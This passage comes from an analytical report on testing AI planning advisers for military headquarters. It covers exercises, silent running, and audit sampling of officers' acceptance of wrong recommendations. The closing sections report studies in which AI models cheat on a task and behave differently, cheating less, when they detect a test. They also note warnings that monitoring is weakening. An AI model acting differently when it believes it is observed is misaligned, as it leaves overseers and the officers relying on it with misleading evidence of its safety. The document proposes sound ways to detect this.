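| Method | What it could add | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| War game with two sides | Which bad plans could matter in a campaign, and how officers argue about them | What caused a difference between two games |
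| Simulation without people | The cost of accepting bad plans, over hundreds of runs | Whether officers would accept them |
| Real staff, simulated battle | How often officers reject bad plans, with comparison groups | The effects of danger and long use |
| Field trial with real equipment | Whether officers still catch mistakes when equipment fails and everyone is tired | The cause of any change |

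Kass describes a way to combine simulation with a large exercise. Analysts first simulate the battle many times to find the critical moments and the best arrangement of the friendly force. They then hold the exercise, adjust the simulation until it matches what happened, and rerun it with different decisions.

In a study of reliance, the simulation could include the share of bad plans that commanders accept. If the exercise put this at 30 per cent, analysts could rerun the battle with shares of 10, 30 and 50 per cent. They might find that the convoys lost to bad plans make little difference to the battle until the share passes 50 per cent. In that case, the service would not need to know whether the wartime share was 30 or 40 per cent. But if every accepted mistake risked a strike on a school, even 10 per cent could be too high.

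The Australian Army's analysts prefer to start with realistic methods, according to *A Framework for Determining the Validation of Analytical Campaigns in Defence Experimentation* (Bowden and Williams, 2013). They first study real events, or use discussions and war games if the subject is a future force, to learn which factors matter. They then use controlled methods to find causes, and return to realistic ones to check the answers. The ultimate check is to compare the answers with real events.

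One analytical campaign in 2003 compared ten combinations of mortars and artillery, using war games, simulation and mathematical models. The results changed several procurement projects, but the campaign covered only one brigade's plan on one set of terrain. Another campaign began with three types of terrain but, for lack of resources, took only the most dangerous into the later stages. Using several methods therefore doesn't remove a gap that they all share. A campaign on AI advisers could use all of these methods and still never include an enemy who tampers with the software's data.

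Repeating the same kind of trial does even less to fill such gaps. Suppose officers would reject 50 per cent of bad plans in a war, but rested officers who know they are in an exercise reject 70 per cent. One exercise with 29 commanders might give a range of 60 to 80 per cent. Ten such exercises would narrow it to about 67 to 73 per cent. The service would be more confident, but its estimate would still be 20 points too high, because repetition reduces the effect of chance but not any error that all the exercises share.

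Shadish and colleagues make the same point about public policy, where even a small series of similar experiments can't fully predict what will happen when a government adopts a programme. They recommend adding other kinds of evidence, such as surveys of existing practice and histories of similar programmes. They also caution critics against assuming that results don't carry over, since that is an empirical question and some comparisons of laboratory and field studies have found good agreement. For an AI adviser, the most direct way to find out whether exercise results carry over is to collect evidence during operations.

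### Checks during operations

A headquarters can run the AI silently, giving it the same reports as the staff but storing its recommendations where the staff cannot see them. Officers decide as usual, and analysts later compare their decisions with the AI's recommendations. A tool that makes 500 recommendations a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong would produce about 300 mistakes in 60 days, far more than most exercises could supply. The mistakes would also come from real reports, with their gaps and contradictions.

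Silent running measures how often the software is right, but not how far officers would defer to it, because they never see its advice. It still helps in studying deference. The staff's own decisions show how often officers, unaided, make the same mistakes as the software, and organisers can plant the software's real mistakes in the next exercise instead of guessing what a wartime mistake looks like.

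The staff and the software can agree and both be wrong, for example when both use a database that still lists a school as a barracks. Analysts therefore have to use evidence from outside that database to check some of the cases in which the two agree.

Silent running also delays the benefits of a good tool. A tool that warns aircrew of missiles can't save anyone while its warnings are hidden, so a commander may reasonably cut the silent period short.

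Once officers can see the advice, the software can log whether they accept or override it, as it does in a planted-error exercise. This would supply part of the count that is missing from the Patriot and Maven cases. If an officer has to type a reason to reject a recommendation but can accept one with a click, officers will be more inclined to accept. Officers who expect an inquiry to read their reasons may also write them to protect themselves. A service could reduce both problems by asking for reasons on a random sample of both acceptances and rejections, and by keeping the log separate from personnel files.

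A log of AI recommendations can't show which ones were wrong. Investigations identify mistakes only when they cause visible harm, but auditors who choose cases at random would find others too. They need to sample rejected recommendations as well as accepted ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommendations audited | 300 | 100 |
| Found to be wrong | 6 | 60 |
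| Estimated number wrong | 200 | 600 |

The software made about 800 wrong recommendations, and officers accepted about 200 of them (25 per cent). They rejected about 400 of its roughly 10,200 correct recommendations (4 per cent). A planted-error exercise measures the same two rates, so the service could compare these figures directly with its exercise results.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only six mistakes. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the number of wrong recommendations that officers accepted could be from about 75 to 430, which would put the acceptance rate between 11 and 42 per cent. Auditing 1,200 accepted recommendations instead of 300 would roughly halve this uncertainty.

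Auditors can't settle every case. If software identifies a vehicle as a tank, a person can check the sensor data, but Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data* that operators can't know in advance whether a plan will work. Even the result may not show whether the plan was a good one, since it may have failed despite being the best available, or succeeded even though it rested on a chance pattern in the data.

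Pfaff proposes that commanders and staffs assess the whole arrangement of people, software and data in every decision cycle, and watch for signs that its picture of the battlefield is drifting away from actual conditions. This could expose a problem months before an audit would. But staffs who judge their own performance may miss the same mistakes again. Auditors can at least check the factual parts of a plan, such as whether a bridge could bear the trucks or a missile had the range, without deciding whether another plan would have been better.

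Before a headquarters starts using the tool, the service could publish what it expects auditors to find. For example, it might predict that officers will accept between 20 and 40 per cent of wrong recommendations in the first 90 days, and promise to require a second officer's approval if the share exceeds 50 per cent. This would prevent officials from presenting any outcome as a success. If the figures would help an enemy, the service could lodge them with an outside auditor and publish them after the war. Comparing predictions with results across several tools and operations would show how well the service's exercises forecast officers' behaviour in war, and in which direction they tend to err.

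### When the adviser changes

Suppliers often update AI models after a trial. If it takes six months to organise an exercise with 29 commanders and the supplier replaces the model every three months, the results will be about a model that is no longer in use.

An update can make a planning tool more accurate overall and still lead officers to miss its mistakes. If they have learned to check only its fuel estimates, they may not notice that a new version gets the fuel right but makes mistakes with bridges. A service can look for such changes before any officer sees the new version by running it on saved reports and comparing its recommendations with the old version's. If the two differ mainly on bridges, the service can tell its staffs to check bridges.

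Some AI models also behave differently when they have signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The previous version cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without the line and 53 per cent with it. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

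Anthropic's audits of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, point the same way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's reviewers found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. More generally, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

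None of this research involved military planning, but exercises are easy to recognise. Their messages often carry the word "exercise" so that nobody mistakes them for real orders, and their scenarios may feature invented countries or future dates. A model that is more careful during tests would make fewer mistakes in an exercise than in a war, and officers would then trust it too much. A model might instead propose riskier plans in an exercise if its data suggest that nobody can get hurt.

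This problem affects planted errors less, because the organisers write the bad advice themselves. An exercise can therefore still measure how often officers accept wrong advice, even if it misrepresents how often the software is wrong. Planted errors are less reliable if officers can question a live model, because its answers might also depend on whether it recognises the exercise.

Analysts could use silent running to test for the effect. They could take the real reports that the AI received during operations, add exercise markings, and run the software on them again. They should also rerun it on the unmarked reports, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the recommendations change more with the markings than without them, the model is responding to the markings. The test takes none of the officers' time, so a service could repeat it with every update.
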